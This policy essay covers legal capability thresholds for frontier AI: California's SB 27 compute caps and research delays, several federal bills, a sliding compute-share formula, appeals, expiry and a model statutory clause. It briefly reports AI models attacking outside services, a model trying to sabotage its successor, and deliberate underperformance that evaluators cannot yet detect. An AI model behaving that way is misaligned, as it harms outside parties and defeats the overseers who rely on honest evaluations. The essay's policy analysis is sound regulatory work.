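The table assumes a threshold of 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a standard error of one point, and no prior reason to think the model is above or below the threshold. The relative harms of wrongly imposing and wrongly withholding each consequence are invented.

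| Consequence | Cost of imposing it wrongly, if withholding it wrongly costs 1 | Probability of a breach needed | Reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the regulator | 1/19 | 5% | 163.4 |
| Further tests and tighter security | 1/5 | 17% | 164.0 |
| Limits on use and release | 1 | 50% | 165.0 |
| Halt to training and use | 4 | 80% | 165.8 |

The ratios also depend on the danger. If the model might help someone start a pandemic, wrongly allowing it to stay in use could be far worse than wrongly halting it, and the regulator should then act on a much lower probability. A two-week halt also does much less harm than an indefinite one, so a law can allow it on weaker evidence.

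A halt should require both a higher score and direct evidence of the danger. The regulator should have to show that the model has performed the feared act or a safe task of equal difficulty. A real incident should also be enough for a temporary halt, whatever the model's score. When OpenAI's unreleased models attacked outside services in July, the problem was clear without an index.

### Who is covered by California's SB 27, and what it limits

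California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would place continuing limits on a few companies, whether or not any of them has built a dangerous model. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's main limits as applying to a "very large frontier developer". Such a company has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

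The 12-month total tests whether high spending persists. A company that spends $80 million a month on frontier research never qualifies, while one that spends $100 million a month qualifies in its eleventh month. A company would presumably stop qualifying once its 12-month spending fell to $1 billion or less.

Two limits would start on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a company's compute that it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would delay the use of new models in that research. For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier designs or training methods.

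The bill leaves both numbers blank, so nobody can yet say how strict it is. For scale, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable. The paper roughly estimates that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. But if the example company's total compute tripled every year, 15% of it would be as much compute as the original 64% after about 16 months.

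The delay runs from the last change to the weights, which stops a company from retraining an old model into a new one and keeping the old date. But a company that retrains a model to fix a safety fault also has to wait again before using it for research. An exception for repairs would help, if an evaluator confirmed that the repair had not made the model more capable.

### The state's further powers

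From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety. Mowshowitz interprets these powers as possibly including an absolute limit on capability. Cal OES would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. A developer could sue, arguing that the office had overlooked a less burdensome option, and the lawsuit might delay a limit for months. The requirement would also protect developers from arbitrary limits and give a court something definite to check.

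SB 27 thus combines an automatic consequence with a discretionary one. Focal News reports that Cal OES would also review and adjust the cap and the delay every quarter. That is frequent enough to keep up with AI, but it would give companies four chances a year to lobby for looser limits.

### Verification, small models and other weaknesses

Covered companies would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their use of compute, and the results of staff surveys, partly about how much AI helps staff with their work. Independent verification of these reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own until then. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it would fall to a quarter over those eighteen months.

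Developers could also choose how to count their operations. Suppose a company has equal numbers of two kinds of chip and does all its research on the newer kind. Research takes 67% of its compute if the company counts each newer chip as performing twice as many operations as an older one, but 50% if it counts them equally. The statute should name the counting method, and an inspector should be able to check the figures from the first day.

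The more serious weakness is that the cap and the delay cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that size can probably already beat the older, larger models that a delay of several months would allow. This depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with only 1.6×10^25. The exemption would matter much more if progress were faster, or if the leading models were not far above the limit. The second condition may well hold, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

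Moving research to smaller models could also take a company below the $1 billion threshold, because only spending on frontier research counts. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also worry that start-ups could use the largest companies' newest models for research without delay and pass the results back to those companies.

The maximum daily fine for each violation is $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is also blank. Without it, a violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, which a company spending $10 billion a year on research might accept as a surcharge of less than 4%.

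Despite these faults, Lifland and colleagues support the bill. They work at the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's sponsors. They worry most that it may do too little, too late, since some of them expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that competition keeps companies from adopting even basic safety practices. A limit on all the leading companies would reduce that pressure, although companies outside California's reach could still race ahead. Mowshowitz also supports the bill, but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago because he would have feared that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

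### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what must happen before the government acts.

| Proposal | What brings the consequence into force | Main consequence | Type |
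|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 27 | Research spending and training compute | Cap on research compute, delay before use in research | Automatic, with discretion to go further |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A serious and immediate danger | Government may stop the model | Discretionary |
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | No release without approval | Licence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a listed "precursor" trait | Ban | Automatic |

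The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The word "immediate" could cause the same trouble as "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill, because a judge may decide that a small yearly chance of a very deadly attack does not qualify. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could cover slower dangers, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

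Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for release, so a model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing, rather than stay in use as it would under an emergency power. Licensing is therefore safer when the regulator is slow or timid, but it delays every harmless model. A licence for release also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

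The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make its ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also ban systems with listed precursor traits. A list of traits has no numerical threshold that can go out of date, and it describes what legislators fear more directly than a FLOP count does. But someone has to decide how much of a trait is enough. If a list included "can improve AI software", it could cover an ordinary coding assistant. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the magazine Reason, makes that objection in its title. A permanent ban also needs a clearer definition than a temporary one, because a developer has no later chance to leave the category.

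A temporary ban reduces the harm from mistakes in the definition. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Legislators who choose a temporary ban should decide in advance what conditions must be met before it ends, or it will expire with nobody better prepared.

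### Adjusting compute shares continuously

Under most of these proposals, a company just below the line has no new duties, while one just above it has all of them. The AI Futures Project proposes instead that the government measure the capabilities of companies' best models, including internal ones, and use the results to adjust how companies must divide their compute. The measure could be the ECI, preferably with some private benchmarks added.

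One simple formula would set the largest permitted share of compute for capability research, S, from the score of the company's best model, C:

S = 60% − 4% × (C − 160), with a minimum of zero

A company whose best model scores 160 may use 60% of its compute for this research. At 165 it may use 40%, and at 170 it may use 20%. A one-point error in the score changes the allowed share by 4 percentage points. If a law instead cut the share from 60% to 20% at a score of 165, the same error could change it by 40 percentage points or not at all.

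The formula gets stricter as capability rises, which slows research and so slows further gains in capability. If a company's score still went from 160 to 174 in a year, the share of its compute going to research would fall to 4%. Even if its total compute tripled in that time, its research compute would drop to a fifth of the original amount. A constant share works less well because it causes most of its delay at low capability, while the AI Futures Project cares most about delay at high capability.

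Continuous adjustment also makes the exact version of the index more important. A recalculation that raised a score from 166 to 169, as happened to GPT-6 Astra, would cut its developer's share from 36% to 24%. The formula also assumes that each additional point adds the same amount of danger, which nobody has shown. Continuous adjustment gives all developers a reason to lower their scores, while a single threshold mainly affects those near it. Evaluators cannot yet reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

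Auditors also have to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They would have AI and human reviewers sort the company's logged jobs, but admit there are many edge cases. The AI Futures Project would avoid some of the problem by requiring companies to publish their safety research, so a company that passed off capability work as safety work would share the benefits with its competitors.

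A compute formula can't replace an emergency power. If a company catches a model trying to sabotage its successor, the company needs to stop using that model, and a smaller research budget won't make it do so. But compute limits have the advantage of treating every company alike, whereas a government could more easily use a vague power to block "dangerous" models against a company it disliked.

### Who declares the breach, and who hears the appeal

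The institute that measures a model should publish a finding of fact, and a separate regulator should decide what happens to the model and issue any order. If the head of the institute knows that a score of 166 will shut down a large company, they will face heavy pressure over that score.

A court can review the order before or after it takes effect. Anthropic's draft would require a judge to approve it first. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the negotiators also considered a role for the federal courts. Their draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

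Aviation law shows how an order can take effect before it is reviewed and still leave the company a way to challenge it. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can revoke an airline's certificate at once. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. An AI law could set the same deadlines for appeals to a court or tribunal that has its own technical experts and can see confidential evidence.

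The appeal should cover whether the testers followed the published method, whether the finding supports the order, and whether a milder measure would be enough. It should not give the developer another chance to argue that the threshold is too low, since that is a matter for the legislature or the body that sets it.

Provisional duties, such as securing the weights, can apply until the tribunal decides. The AI Futures Project suggests halting training by requiring a company to use all its compute to serve outside customers. The company keeps earning money, so a false alarm costs it less. This would not work if customers' use is itself the danger. The company could also still stockpile generated data for later training and keep making its models cheaper to run.

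### Expiry and renewal

Every order should have an end date, perhaps 90 days after it takes effect, but repeated renewals could still keep it in force indefinitely. Under US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 more than forty times. The regulator should therefore have to present new evidence for each renewal, and any renewal after the first should require a tribunal's approval.

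Expiry is also risky if the regulator is merely late or short of staff. When a halt expires, the model should move down one step, to limits on use and release, instead of all duties ending. A halt should not expire if the developer refused access to its model.

### What exit means when a capability is already public

A developer can leave most statuses by retraining the model and having it tested again, showing that its safeguards work, or deleting the weights. Leaving a status should be harder than entering it, as in the EU's Digital Services Act.

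None of these routes is available once somebody has published the weights, because copies are then on thousands of computers and an order to the original developer affects only its own servers. The United States faced a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s, when its export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. By 2000 people could get such software almost anywhere, and the government lifted most of the restrictions.

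Rivals will then ask for the same treatment. Suppose one company's published model and a second company's private model both score 167. The second company can argue that restricting its model protects nobody. Accepting this argument in full would let the least careful developer in the world set everyone's threshold, but rejecting it completely would leave some companies with costly duties that bring little benefit.

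The argument is weaker than it sounds, because running a very large public model takes expensive hardware and some skill. If only one would-be attacker in ten could run it, a chat service offering the same ability without safeguards could give ten times as many attackers access to it. The second company should therefore still have to keep safeguards on its public service. The regulator could lift the ban on the company publishing its model's weights, but only if direct tests show that the model adds nothing dangerous to what is already public.

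For the public as a whole, the end of the emergency status depends on defences. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once programmers repair them, and one that helps design a pathogen is less dangerous if suppliers of synthetic DNA check every order. When a dangerous capability becomes public, the law should require the government to publish a plan for such defences. The emergency status would end when tests showed the defences worked, even if the model had not changed.

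### Revising the threshold after it binds

A threshold is most likely to disappear when it first costs somebody money. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit 78 times since 1960, by the US Treasury's count. AI developers have also revised their own thresholds just as models approached them. But a law that forbade all revision would keep badly chosen thresholds in force.

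The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution handles a similar conflict of interest by delaying any change in Congress members' pay until after the next House election. An AI law could apply a stricter threshold after a short notice period but delay a looser one by a year. The looser threshold would also not apply to models whose training began before the change. The same delay should cover changes to the index, the counting method and the definition of a model, because Poland and Germany both loosened their debt limits without changing the number.

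If the original threshold was badly wrong, the delay would keep the duties in force for harmless models for another year. Allowing developers to rebut the presumption for a single model reduces this problem. A successful rebuttal lifts the duties for that model immediately and leaves the threshold in place for the others.

### A model clause

This clause is for ordinary law. Schedule 1 would contain a frozen version of the index, and Schedule 2 would list dangerous acts with a test for each. The threshold of 165 is only an example.

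1. This section applies to every AI model that a developer has trained or uses, whether or not the developer has released it.
2. The Institute shall measure each model's score on the index in Schedule 1. The developer shall give it the access it needs.
3. The threshold is a score of 165.
4. A breach is sustained when the average of three valid readings, taken within thirty days on at least two question sets that do not overlap, exceeds the threshold.
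5. If the developer's reading differs from the Institute's by more than chance would normally explain, a second measurer, chosen at random from the Regulator's list, shall repeat the test within thirty days. The median of the three results is final.
6. From the first reading above the threshold, the developer shall secure the model's weights and shall not publish them. These duties lapse if the Institute does not complete the readings in time, unless the developer caused the delay.
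7. Within ten days of a sustained breach, the Regulator shall limit the model's use and release or publish its reasons for not doing so. It may halt training or use only if a test or an incident shows that the model can perform an act in Schedule 2.
8. An order takes effect at once. The Tribunal shall rule on a request to suspend it within five days and on an appeal within sixty. The order expires after ninety days unless the Regulator renews it on new evidence, and the Tribunal must approve every renewal after the first. When a halt expires, limits on use and release replace it for ninety days.
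9. The limits end when the developer shows, by the tests in Schedule 2, that the model cannot perform any listed act or that its safeguards reliably prevent this.
10. A change that loosens the threshold, the index or a schedule takes effect after one year, and does not apply to a model whose training began before the change.

| Part | Choice made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity (lines 1 and 2) | A score on a frozen general index, including internal models | It can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field |
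| Threshold (lines 3 and 10) | One number in ordinary law, harder to loosen than to tighten | A number that is too strict stays in force for another year |
| Persistence (line 4) | The average of three readings within thirty days | Averaging does not remove errors that all three readings share |
| Measurer (line 2) | An independent public institute | It needs scarce experts and a secure budget |
| Check (line 5) | A second measurer chosen at random | Few organisations can do the work, and they may use the same methods |
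| Consequence (lines 6 to 8) | Provisional duties, then limits, with direct evidence needed for a halt | The Regulator can keep publishing reasons for doing nothing |
| Exit (lines 8 and 9) | Expiry of each order, or proof by the developer | Tests can't fully prove that an ability is absent, and published weights can't be recalled |
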